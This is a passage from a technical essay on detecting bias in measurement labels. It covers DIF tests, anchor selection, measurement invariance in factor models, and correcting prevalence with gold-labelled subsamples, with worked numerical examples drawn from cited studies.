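A likelihood-ratio test instead compares a model in which both groups share the same item parameters with a model in which the parameters may differ. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) applies this test to a mathematics exam that 729 business and economics students took at the University of Innsbruck. Two groups sat the exam in separate sessions, with 13 items that covered the same topics but used partly different questions. The test statistic was 265, compared with a 5% critical value of 21, so the item difficulties clearly differed between the sessions, but the statistic does not show which items were responsible.

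### Which test to use

For a label with a handful of items and a few hundred cases in each group, logistic regression is a sensible default. It is easy to run, handles a continuous matching score, and checks for both uniform and non-uniform DIF. The Mantel–Haenszel test is just as good when the DIF is roughly uniform, and it produces a single number that testers know how to classify.

Both methods match people on an observed score rather than on the construct. In their review of the methods, *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) explain when this difference matters. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information in the responses about θ, so matching on it works if no item has DIF. Under the two-parameter model, the total score omits some of that information, so a real difference in ability can look like DIF. The count of conditions in the hospital audit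 had the same weakness.

Item response models avoid this problem, but the analyst may choose a curve of the wrong shape. Wallin and Huang cite research on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, in which some of the apparent DIF shrank once the researchers allowed asymmetric curves. Checking flagged items with a second method takes little work, and I would trust few results that the second method doesn't reproduce.

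All of these tests also require the analyst to know which groups to compare. An item might show little DIF by gender or language background and still work differently for multilingual girls. Rasch trees search for such groups by splitting people on recorded characteristics wherever the item difficulties change. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts the idea to machine learning by searching for groups in which a model's errors are larger or more skewed. But it calculates those errors from the recorded label, so it cannot detect bias in the label itself.

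### Sample size and multiple testing

Maeda and Lu say a DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of people per group for each item. In their data on American school tests, the average standard error was 0.27 for the comparison of girls and boys, where an average of 1,323 girls answered each item. It was 0.47 for the comparison of Native American and White students. There were 2,745 White students per item but only 166 Native American students, and the smaller group largely determines the precision. When no items are flagged for a small group, the analysis may have had little chance of detecting DIF.

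Testing many items creates the opposite risk, false flags. A 5% test on 20 items without DIF will flag one on average. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organisation ACT, checked the Mantel–Haenszel procedure in simulations and found false flags at about the expected rate. So if an analyst flags only about 5% of items, many of the flags may be false. A stricter threshold removes some false flags but also misses more real DIF.

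Most researchers adjust for the number of tests and require a minimum effect. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* flagged an item only if its p-value was below 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction (which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests) and the expected item scores differed by at least a set amount. *An item response theory analysis of an item pool*, on a quality-of-life questionnaire, instead required DIF to account for more than 2% of the variance. With a large dataset, the minimum effect matters more than the correction, because even trivial differences become statistically significant.

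### Why a shared bias is invisible

Every method so far requires putting the two groups on a common scale. Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression use the total score to do this, and item response models use a set of anchor items that the analyst assumes work the same way in both groups. Either way, the analyst is judging the items against other items from the same test.

Suppose an exam's wording makes every question harder for the focal group by the same amount. A focal-group student who gets 6 out of 10 would have done better on a fair exam, and is therefore more able than a reference-group student who also gets 6. When an analyst matches these two students by total score, the focal-group student's extra ability offsets the extra difficulty, and they do equally well on each item. No item shows DIF, so the exam looks fair and the focal group looks less able.

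The algebra makes the same point. Take the two-parameter model with uniform DIF, add a constant c to the θ of everyone in the focal group, and subtract a·c from each item's δ. Then

a(θ + c − b) + (δ − a·c) = a(θ − b) + δ.

Every response has the same probability as before, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, with three or more items and large enough groups, this shift is the only thing the data leave undetermined in their version of the model. But the shift can hide a bias completely, because if every item has δ = a·c, the analyst can set all the DIF to zero and attribute the whole difference to ability.

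Lower ability and harder items can produce the same answers, just as two explanations fitted the same bills in the first section's ledger. Likewise, if doctors under-record every kind of illness in one group to the same degree, comparing the diagnoses with each other will not reveal the under-recording.

The data do determine how items differ relative to each other. In the Rasch model, the shift changes every δ by the same amount, so the difference between any two stays the same. An analyst can therefore establish that two items work differently, but not which one is faulty.

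Wallin and Huang illustrate the consequences with five Rasch items, the first three of which have no DIF. The table shows their example, along with a third solution in which the effects average zero.

| How the analyst sets the scale | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in focal group's average θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 is the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
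| Effects average zero | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. With item 5 as the anchor, the three sound items appear biased against the focal group, and the item with the most DIF appears to have none.

### Choosing anchors

The best reason to trust an anchor item is knowledge of its content. In the Innsbruck exam, nearly every other item appeared to differ between the sessions when item 1 was the anchor. With item 10 as the anchor, only items 1, 7 and 9 differed much. Zeileis prefers the second result because item 10 asked students in both sessions to solve the same kind of system of equations, with only the coefficients changed. With item 12, the anchor selected by an automatic method, the same three items appeared harder in the second session.

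When the items' content doesn't indicate which ones to use as anchors, analysts often use purification. They begin by treating all the items as anchors, remove any that show DIF, and repeat the tests with the remaining items until the set stops changing. This works if the first round is roughly right, but the set may stop changing and still be wrong. According to *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022), purification no longer controls false positives when a moderate share of the items, such as a quarter, is biased in the same direction.

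Other methods choose the shift c directly, by assuming something about the overall pattern of DIF:

- **Smallest total DIF.** Chen and colleagues choose the shift that makes the sum of the absolute DIF effects as small as possible. In the Rasch model, this means setting the median effect to zero. Their method also gives valid confidence intervals and p-values, which purification does not, because purification uses the same data to select the anchors and to test the items.
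- **Most unequal DIF.** Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, borrow the Gini Index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. They look for the shift at which a few items have nearly all the DIF and the rest have almost none. In the five-item example, the index is 0.63 at the true values and 0.34 with item 5 as the anchor, so the method recovers the truth.
- **Robust scaling.** Halpin treats each item as a separate estimate of the difference between the groups. Most of the estimates should agree, and an item with DIF will be an outlier. The method gives outliers less weight, and ignores them entirely if they are far enough from the rest.

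Each of these methods can fail if most items are biased in the same direction. Suppose the true effects were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The median is 0.6, and the Gini Index is also highest at a shift of 0.6. Either method would therefore clear items 3 and 4 and flag items 1 and 2, the only unbiased ones. Halpin's guarantee likewise applies only when fewer than half the items have DIF, and even then it limits the bias in the estimate rather than ruling it out.

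The assumption that most items are sound is plausible for a professionally written exam, but less so for a set of billing categories that all depend on access to care. Strobl and colleagues warn that analysts cannot test such assumptions on real data in advance. Without outside evidence, the most an analyst can do is try several defensible anchors and report whether the conclusions change, as Wallin and Huang recommend.

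A developer who uses only the total score may care less about which items have DIF than about whether DIF affects the comparison between groups. Items that favour opposite groups can offset each other in the total, while several small effects in the same direction can add up. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) proposes estimating the difference between the groups twice, once with all the items and once with less weight on those that show DIF. If the two estimates are close, any DIF the method can detect has little effect on the comparison. A bias shared by all the items would affect both estimates equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. The factor models in the next section allow a similar comparison for ratings and other graded measures, but they need the same kind of assumption to set the scale.

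### Why DIF is not proof of unfairness

An item can have DIF because it measures part of the construct that the other items mostly don't cover. Suppose an illness index includes back pain, and manual workers have more of it than office workers with the same total score. The item has DIF by occupation. But if back pain is part of what the designer means by illness, removing the item would make the index worse and understate the needs of manual workers.

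Maeda and Lu found evidence that this is common in school tests. They collected 42,180 English and mathematics items written for American students in grades 3 to 11, along with DIF statistics for eight pairs of groups. They trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text alone. On items it had not seen, the model explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and White students, for whom there was much less data. To find out which words influenced the predictions, Maeda and Lu used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the parts of its input.

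Many of the words were ordinary subject vocabulary. "Narrator", "summarize" and "evidence" were associated with DIF favouring girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with DIF favouring boys. "Equation", "quotient" and "multiplication" were associated with DIF favouring Black and Hispanic students relative to White students. These words relate to skills the tests are designed to cover, and Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the DIF reflects real differences in those skills between students with similar overall scores.

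For example, girls may do better on writing items than boys with the same total score. Those boys must then do better on the other items, but analysts flag the writing items because they are the minority. If most items had tested writing, analysts would presumably have flagged the others instead. This is a milder form of the circularity problem, because analysts are in effect judging the other items against the most common type.

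The study does not show that DIF is always harmless. Names such as "John", "Aaron" and "Karen" were associated with DIF in favour of White students, and it's hard to see what skill a name would measure. But the lists also include words such as "a" and "is", which are probably noise. The evidence is correlational, because Maeda and Lu did not rewrite any items and give them to students to see whether the DIF went away. The test writers had also followed fairness guidelines, so flagrantly biased items were presumably rarer than in a label designed without fairness in mind.

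The designer has to decide whether an English exam should measure writing skill, or whether an illness index should count back pain, because the statistics cannot determine this. Preferably, the designer decides before finding out which group the choice favours.

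## Testing measurement invariance with factor models

The tests in the previous section examine one item at a time, mostly items scored right or wrong. Many labels instead combine graded measures, such as several five-point ratings or spending in several categories. For these labels, analysts usually use factor analysis, which models all the items at once and treats each one as a noisy measure of the same unobserved construct. They then check whether the items relate to the construct in the same way in every group, a property called measurement invariance.

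### The definition and the model

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, which credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. A set of measurements x is invariant across groups if

F(x | η, G) = F(x | η),

where F is the distribution of x, and η is the construct, written Y\* in earlier sections. This is the condition for an unbiased label again, applied to all the items together. It covers the whole distribution, so the groups must have the same spread of scores at each level of the construct, not just the same average.

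To test the condition, analysts assume that each item rises in a straight line with the construct:

x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε.

For an item in group g, the intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero, and the loading λ is how many points it rises per unit of η. Λ_g is the list of loadings. The residual ε is everything else that affects the answer. If an item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5, someone with η = 1 scores 2.5 on average.

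Nobody observes η, so the analyst fits the model to the items' averages and covariances. If the construct has mean κ_g and variance φ_g in group g, then

average of x = τ_g + Λ_g κ_g,

covariance of x = Λ_g φ_g Λ_g′ + Θ_g,

where Θ_g contains the residual variances. The first equation has the ambiguity that runs through this whole subject, since a group's average can be high because of its intercepts or because of its construct mean.

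### Four steps

Analysts fit a series of models, each of which holds more of these quantities equal across groups.

| Step | What the model holds equal | Comparison between groups that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | None in numbers, only that the items have the same structure |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | How much the construct varies, and how steeply other variables rise with it |
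| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | The average level of the construct, and average scores |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | The chance that people with the same level of the construct pass a cut-off |

The scalar step matters most for a label that averages several items. Suppose a label is the mean of four ratings, and two of them are 0.4 points higher in group B than in group A at every level of the construct. Then B's average score is (0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2 points higher, even if the groups do not differ in the construct. An analyst who stops at the metric step will miss this, because adding a constant to an item does not change its covariances.

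Equal intercepts and loadings are enough for comparing averages, but Meredith argues that fair selection also requires equal residual variances. Suppose people of the same ability in two groups have an expected score of 60 on a test with a pass mark of 70. If the residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 10 in the other, about 2% of these people pass in the first group and 16% in the second.

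### Deciding whether a step holds

Each model has a χ² statistic, which measures how far its predicted averages and covariances are from the observed ones. Adding constraints raises χ², and the analyst checks whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. In Meredith's example, 86 women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests. A model that let some tests have their own sex difference had a χ² of 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom. When Meredith required all the differences in average scores to come from the underlying abilities, χ² rose to 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom. The rise of 47.8 on 8 degrees of freedom is far above the 5% critical value of 15.5, so scalar invariance fails. One of the tests responsible covered general information, and Meredith attributes the sex difference on it to the men having had more education.

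Like the DIF tests, this one flags trivial differences in a large sample, so researchers also look at two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × N)),

where N is the sample size. (Some software also multiplies by the square root of the number of groups.) By the usual rules of thumb, a step fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015.

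These cut-offs come from simulations and may not suit a particular dataset. The 0.01 limit on the drop in CFI isn't based on how much bias would be harmful. When the items are strongly correlated, the unrelated-items model fits very poorly, so a given rise in χ² barely changes CFI. RMSEA can improve when the analyst adds a false constraint, because the constraint also adds a degree of freedom to the denominator. Both rules compare one model with another, so a configural model that is wrong in the same way in every group can pass all the later steps. The estimated intercept differences and their effect on the final score, as in the 0.2-point example, are more informative to report.

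### Partial invariance and alignment

When scalar invariance fails, the most common repair is partial invariance. The analyst keeps the loadings and intercepts equal across groups for the items that seem to work alike, called anchors, and lets the others differ. The estimated group difference in the construct then depends only on the anchors.

In the four-item example, the gaps between groups are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. If every loading is 1 and the items are equally precise, the estimate depends on the anchors as follows.

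| Items held equal | Estimated difference in the construct | Items that appear biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 and 4, by +0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 1 and 2, by −0.4 |
| All four | 0.2 | None, but the model fits worse |

The first two rows fit the data equally well, so the choice between them has to rest on what the items ask.

Picking anchors by hand is impractical for a survey of 40 countries. The alignment method instead starts from the configural model and chooses each group's construct mean and variance to minimise the total difference between groups in the items' loadings and intercepts. Each difference counts as roughly its square root, so one difference of 0.4 adds 0.63 to the total, while four differences of 0.1 add 1.26. The method therefore tends to produce solutions in which most items differ very little between groups and a few differ a lot.

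Suppose we add a fifth item, which has no gap, to the example. A construct difference of 0 leaves two items off by 0.4, for a total loss of 1.26, while a difference of 0.4 leaves three items off by 0.4, for a loss of 1.90. Alignment therefore selects 0, which is correct. With the original four items, the two solutions tie. If most of the items were biased in the same direction, alignment would select the wrong answer, like the anchor-selection methods in the previous section.

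### Ratings with ordered categories

When raters choose from "poor", "fair" and "good", factor models assume that each rater has a continuous underlying reaction and picks a category according to which thresholds the reaction exceeds. Two groups with the same reactions can then give different ratings because one has a lower threshold for "good". In these models, the scalar step holds the thresholds equal across groups.

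*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance supports fewer comparisons with ordered categories than with continuous items. Comparing raw averages of ratings also requires equal residual variances. For example, suppose two groups have the same level of the construct, the same loadings and the same thresholds, and their average reaction to a yes-or-no item is one unit below the threshold for "yes". If the residual standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, 16% of the first group and 31% of the second will say yes, a difference of 15 points in their raw averages.

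### A full example: authoritarianism and child-rearing

American political scientists often measure authoritarianism with four questions about which qualities matter more in children, such as independence or respect for elders. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on this scale but have more egalitarian policy preferences. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, Zheng (2026) asks whether the questions mean the same thing to both groups. Choosing respect for elders, for example, may reflect family norms more than a liking for hierarchy.

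Zheng used four national surveys: the American National Election Studies (ANES) of 2008 and 2016, the 2008 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP) and the 2016 Nationscape. Zheng combined each set of four child-rearing questions with four anchor items on other subjects, such as enjoying complex problems or finding it easy to relax. Metric invariance held in all four surveys, but scalar invariance did not hold in any of them.

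| Survey | Rise in χ² at the metric step | p | Rise in χ² at the scalar step | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 ANES | 4.6 on 7 df | 0.71 | 59.7 on 5 df | 0.001 |
| 2008 CCAP | 10.6 on 7 df | 0.16 | 51.5 on 3 df | < 0.001 |
| 2016 ANES | 7.0 on 7 df | 0.43 | 15.5 on 3 df | 0.001 |
| 2016 Nationscape | 12.1 on 7 df | 0.10 | 137.5 on 9 df | < 0.001 |

The RMSEA rule would have led to the opposite conclusion. With the χ² values that Zheng reports, the formula above gives an RMSEA that rises by less than 0.015 at the scalar step in two of the four surveys and falls in the other two.

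Zheng then fitted a partial model. In most of the surveys, Black respondents needed a lower level of authoritarianism than White respondents to choose the authoritarian answer, so the raw scale overstates the gap. A smaller gap remained after the correction in every survey except the CCAP. Zheng concludes that Black Americans do score higher on the underlying trait.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, mainly because of the anchors. An anchor has to measure the construct, since the model infers a group's level of authoritarianism from its anchor scores. In the CCAP, the anchors have loadings of only about 0.04, so a difference of one standard deviation in authoritarianism would hardly change the answers, and a 0.1-point gap with an unrelated cause would look like 2.5 standard deviations of authoritarianism. Forcing unrelated items onto one factor probably also explains why the configural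 model fits badly in three of the surveys, with a χ² of 349 on 40 degrees of freedom in the 2008 ANES. In Zheng's simulations, the partial model recovered the true gap well, but the simulated anchors measured the construct and were unbiased by design.

The real anchors failed their own scalar test in three of the four surveys, so the failures in the table may be partly due to the anchors rather than the child-rearing questions. In the fourth, the 2016 ANES, the anchors passed and the configural model fitted well, so it provides the best evidence that the child-rearing questions work differently for the two groups.

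Finally, it isn't clear which items the partial model corrected. The main text describes holding the anchors equal and freeing the child-rearing questions, but an appendix describes the reverse. In the appendix's estimates for the 2016 ANES, three of the four child-rearing thresholds are identical for Black and White respondents, which fits the appendix's description. If the appendix is right, the model treated the suspect questions as unbiased, and the remaining gap may be essentially the original one.

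### When the label is a single item

Most labels in machine learning have no companion items. The hospital algorithm learned from total cost alone, and a reward model learns from a single click, even if raters interpret "helpful" differently. A single item gives only one average and one variance per group. These two numbers are not enough to estimate an intercept, a loading, a residual variance, and the construct's own mean and variance, so none of the four steps is possible.

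The best solution is to collect more items, for instance by asking raters several narrower questions. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, recommends this too, but proposes a method for cases where only one item exists. It assumes that every group uses the same thresholds τ_k, and gives each group its own location μ_g and discrimination λ_g:

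P(Y = k | G = g) = Φ(λ_g(μ_g − τ_k)) − Φ(λ_g(μ_g − τ_{k+1})),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The discrimination is one divided by the standard deviation of the group's underlying reactions. "Heteroskedastic" means that this standard deviation may differ between groups. Because only relative positions matter, the analyst fixes the average location at zero and the average discrimination at one.

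The method then adds a penalty for differences between groups, usually the square-root penalty from alignment, and refits the model with stronger and weaker penalties. Padgett suggests flagging a group if its location is more than 0.255 from zero, which changes the probability of a response by ten percentage points (for example, from 50% to 60%), or if its discrimination is outside 0.9 to 1.1. The confidence interval should also exclude the value for no difference.

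Padgett tried this on a question about happiness asked in many countries. Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey were outside the location bounds over a wide range of penalties, while Kenya and Egypt were outside only when the penalty was weak. The question's discrimination was low in India. Padgett acknowledges that Indonesians may be happier or may tend to give higher answers, and the method can't distinguish the two. Likewise, the question may separate happy from unhappy people less well in India, or Indians' answers may be more varied.

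So the method tests whether the distribution of answers differs between groups. We can interpret a difference in location as bias only if we assume that the groups have the same average level of the construct, and a difference in discrimination as bias only if we assume that the construct varies equally within each group. Both assumptions are usually in dispute. In the two-world ledger from the first section, the method would flag group B for its lower costs in both worlds.

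Padgett's method also needs at least three ordered categories. A yes-or-no label such as rearrest gives only one proportion per group, which isn't enough to estimate both a location and a discrimination. With four or more categories, the assumption of shared thresholds can be tested against the data, provided that the underlying reactions are normally distributed. The method is best used to choose which groups to investigate by other means.

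### Is invariance required for comparing groups?

Many methodologists consider scalar invariance a precondition for comparing averages. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) extend this view to language models that take human personality tests. If invariance fails, they argue, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the two populations, and either way the scores don't mean the same thing.

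The psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke disagree, pointing out that a failure of scalar invariance just means that the difference between the groups varies from item to item. A drug's effect also varies from patient to patient, but researchers still report an average effect. If a questionnaire always uses the same five items, it doesn't matter that using only four of them would have given another result. Dropping or freeing the items that differ may reduce validity, as removing back pain from the illness index would. With several groups, partial invariance can mean comparing Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, adds that invariance isn't sufficient for validity either, because of the shared biases described in the previous section.

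The average over a fixed set of items is well defined, but its usefulness depends on whether the items define the construct or only stand in for it. If a health service defines "need" as the sum of five listed conditions, the sum is correct by definition. In the hospital audit, spending only stood in for illness. Black patients had lower spending on surgery and higher spending on emergency visits than equally ill White patients. Average spending across those categories doesn't measure illness equally well in both groups. Most proxy labels also only stand in for the construct, so for them a failure of invariance is a reason to investigate.

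In *Against the Mainstream*, the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues object to the tests themselves, arguing that non-invariance is an arithmetic artifact of large group differences on scales with a fixed top and bottom. If half of a country agrees with a statement, the variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.25. If 95% agree, the variance is only 0.0475, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Low variance weakens the correlations between items, and therefore the loadings, even if everybody understands the question in the same way. Welzel and colleagues would rather judge a measure by whether it correlates as expected with other differences between countries.

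Their critics, including Meuleman and colleagues, reply that such correlations are informative only if the measure is comparable across countries. Health costs illustrate the danger of relying on these correlations, since they correlate with illness, age and hospital visits as expected. The arithmetic is right, but it applies mainly when analysts treat ratings as continuous. A model with thresholds allows for the fixed ends of the scale, so anyone testing a label whose groups are near the top or bottom should use one.

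Bratt argues in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of composite scores. That seems right for describing how countries answer a questionnaire, but it is harder to defend when a score determines who gets treatment.

### Invariant measurement and invariant prediction

A label that passes every test above can still look biased by another standard, predictive invariance, which requires that people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. Measurement invariance instead requires the same distribution of scores among people with the same level of the construct. Roger Millsap, a psychometrician, proved in the 1990s that when groups differ in their average level of the construct, both can hold only under restrictive conditions.

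For example, suppose a selection test works the same way for applicants from groups A and B at every level of ability, but a larger share of group A has high ability.

| True ability | Chance of selection in either group | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the required level | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Just below | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Just above | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Far above | 100% | 40% | 10% |

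In group A, 91% of the people selected are truly qualified, compared with 73% in group B. The test's sensitivity, the share of qualified people it selects, is 87% in A and 80% in B, because B's qualified members are more often borderline. Its specificity, the share of unqualified people it rejects, is 80% in A and 87% in B. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) derives this pattern for tests of a single construct when groups differ in their average but not in their variance. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects and generalises the results.

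Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, gives a formula for the size of the conflict when the score is a sum of items. Let ω be the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the construct, and suppose it is the same in both groups. Under scalar invariance, people from different groups with the same score differ in their expected level of the construct by

κ(1 − ω),

where κ is the difference between the groups' averages. A score is partly luck, and a high scorer from a low-scoring group is more likely to have been lucky. If the groups are half a standard deviation apart and the reliability is 0.8, equal scorers differ by 0.1 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.95, they differ by only 0.025.

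Measurement invariance bears on the old argument about whether the SAT favours Black students, since the test predicted higher college grades than they earned. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) sets out conditions under which such errors arise even when the tests and the grades are both invariant. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) tested both measurement and prediction invariance with data from 176 American colleges. Nearly a quarter of the significant differences in prediction between groups were no longer significant after the researchers allowed for measurement error in the test scores.

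The SAT's mathematics section was not invariant, however. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on it than White students with the same level of the underlying factor. The test therefore appeared to disadvantage Black students as a measure, although it appeared to favour them as a predictor. The finding of measurement bias assumes that at least one of the other measures in the model was unbiased.

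One can argue for putting either kind of invariance first. Sočan points out that practitioners see only the score, so they need to know whether equal scores imply the same expected level of the trait. Meredith is concerned with giving equally qualified people an equal chance of selection. An employer could satisfy Sočan's condition by adjusting each applicant's score towards their group's average, but people from different groups would then get different scores for identical answers. A more reliable measure reduces the conflict without this adjustment and should be the first thing to try.

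Measurement invariance is the relevant standard for auditing a label because label bias is defined among cases with the same level of the construct. When the construct is graded and the auditor has divided it into "ill" and "healthy", unequal sensitivity alone does not prove label bias. The auditor also needs to check whether one group has more cases close to the dividing line.

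## Checking the label on a subsample with trusted labels

A gold label, such as a physician's examination, comes from outside the set of items, so it can reveal a bias that all of them share and that comparing them with each other would miss. With gold labels for a few hundred cases, an auditor can estimate how often the proxy is wrong in each group and correct the groups' averages.

For a yes-or-no label, the sensitivity, P(Y = 1 | Y\* = 1, G), and the specificity, P(Y = 0 | Y\* = 0, G), together determine P(Y | Y\*, G). The label is therefore unbiased between groups exactly when both rates are the same in every group.

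### Collecting the gold labels

The auditor should define the gold label before collecting any, because the definition can change the result. In *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026) checked dementia diagnoses in claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, against a national survey that includes memory tests. The claims had a sensitivity of 50% overall, ranging from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in the East South Central states, around Tennessee and Alabama, though the regional variation narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.06). They found no racial difference in missed cases. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* used the same survey linked to Medicare claims, but found that Black and Hispanic people with dementia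 were less likely than White people to get a timely diagnosis, with odds ratios of 0.71 and 0.61. The first study counted any diagnosis in a three-year window, while the second required a diagnosis close to the date when the survey first detected dementia, and adjusted for demographics and health conditions.

In two-phase sampling, the auditor first records the proxy label for everyone. Within each group, the auditor then draws random samples for gold labelling from both the flagged cases, which the proxy label marks as positive, and the unflagged cases. The sampling rates may differ, but the auditor must know them, because the analysis later weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection.

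The people who assign the gold labels shouldn't see the proxy label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions moved towards them. The same effect in an audit would make the proxy look more accurate than it is. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The auditor should also hide the group from raters where possible. Raters can't judge an answer in a dialect without noticing the dialect, so in that case it matters more that they know the dialect well.

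### Estimating and comparing the error rates

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups are truly ill. The label's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 in group A. In group B, its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.95.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 270 | 210 |
| Ill but missed | 30 | 90 |
| Healthy but flagged | 70 | 35 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 630 | 665 |
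| All flagged | 340 | 245 |

Prevalence according to the label is 34% in A and 24.5% in B, a gap of 9.5 points, although the true prevalence is the same in both. Overall accuracy hardly reveals the problem, since the label is right for 90% of A and 87.5% of B. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), on language models as annotators for social science, recommends checking the error rate within each true class instead of average accuracy.

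To test whether the sensitivities differ, the auditor compares two proportions among the truly positive cases. With n true positives per group, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities and p̄ is their average. For 0.90 and 0.70 this gives 62. Only 30% of cases are positive, so the auditor needs about 207 randomly drawn cases per group. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from roughly 6 to 34 points. The specificities are closer together, and telling 0.90 from 0.95 takes about 435 true negatives per group, or some 620 random cases.

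An auditor who samples flagged and unflagged cases at different rates has to weight the results. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give an example in which an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers check the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients. They find 49 true cases among the flagged and 3 among the unflagged, so the unweighted estimate of sensitivity is 49/52, or 94%. But each flagged patient in the sample represents 2 patients, and each unflagged patient represents 20, so the weighted estimate is 98/(98 + 60), or 62%.

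An unweighted analysis of equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases would make the 20-point difference in sensitivity between groups A and B look like about 7 points. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* found in simulations that ignoring the sampling design gave highly biased estimates when error rates differed between the groups being compared.

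Bhasin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.68 for the corrected sensitivity, which looks much too narrow. The estimate depends heavily on the 3 missed cases among 50 unflagged patients. The paper's own interval for that proportion is 2% to 16%, which puts the sensitivity anywhere from 0.38 to 0.83.

Splitting gold labels evenly between flagged and unflagged cases is often an inefficient way to estimate sensitivity, though Bhasin and colleagues describe it as efficient, because all the missed cases are among the unflagged. In group B, 207 gold labels split evenly would give a standard error of about 5.7 points for the sensitivity. A plain random sample of the same size would give about 4.7 points if the auditor reweights it to match the share of flagged cases known from the first phase. Oversampling flagged cases is more useful for studying false alarms.

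### Correcting a group's prevalence

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978, corrects a recorded prevalence by inverting the label's errors. Let π be the true prevalence in a group and p the share of cases that the label flags. Flagged cases are either true positives or false alarms, so

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π),

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Collecting the terms in π gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)π + (1 − Sp), and therefore

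π = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ J, with J = Se + Sp − 1.

J is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for an uninformative one. If J is 0, the label flags the same share of cases whatever the true prevalence, so no correction is possible.

An auditor who assumes that the label works equally well in both groups might use the average sensitivity, 0.80, and the average specificity, 0.925. J is then 0.725, and the corrected prevalences are (0.34 − 0.075)/0.725 = 36.6% in A and (0.245 − 0.075)/0.725 = 23.4% in B. The false gap grows from 9.5 to about 13.1 points. A shared correction always widens the gap because it subtracts the same amount from both groups and then divides their difference by a number below 1. With each group's own rates, the corrected prevalences are (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 30% in A and (0.245 − 0.05)/0.65 = 30% in B.

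The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] ÷ J²,

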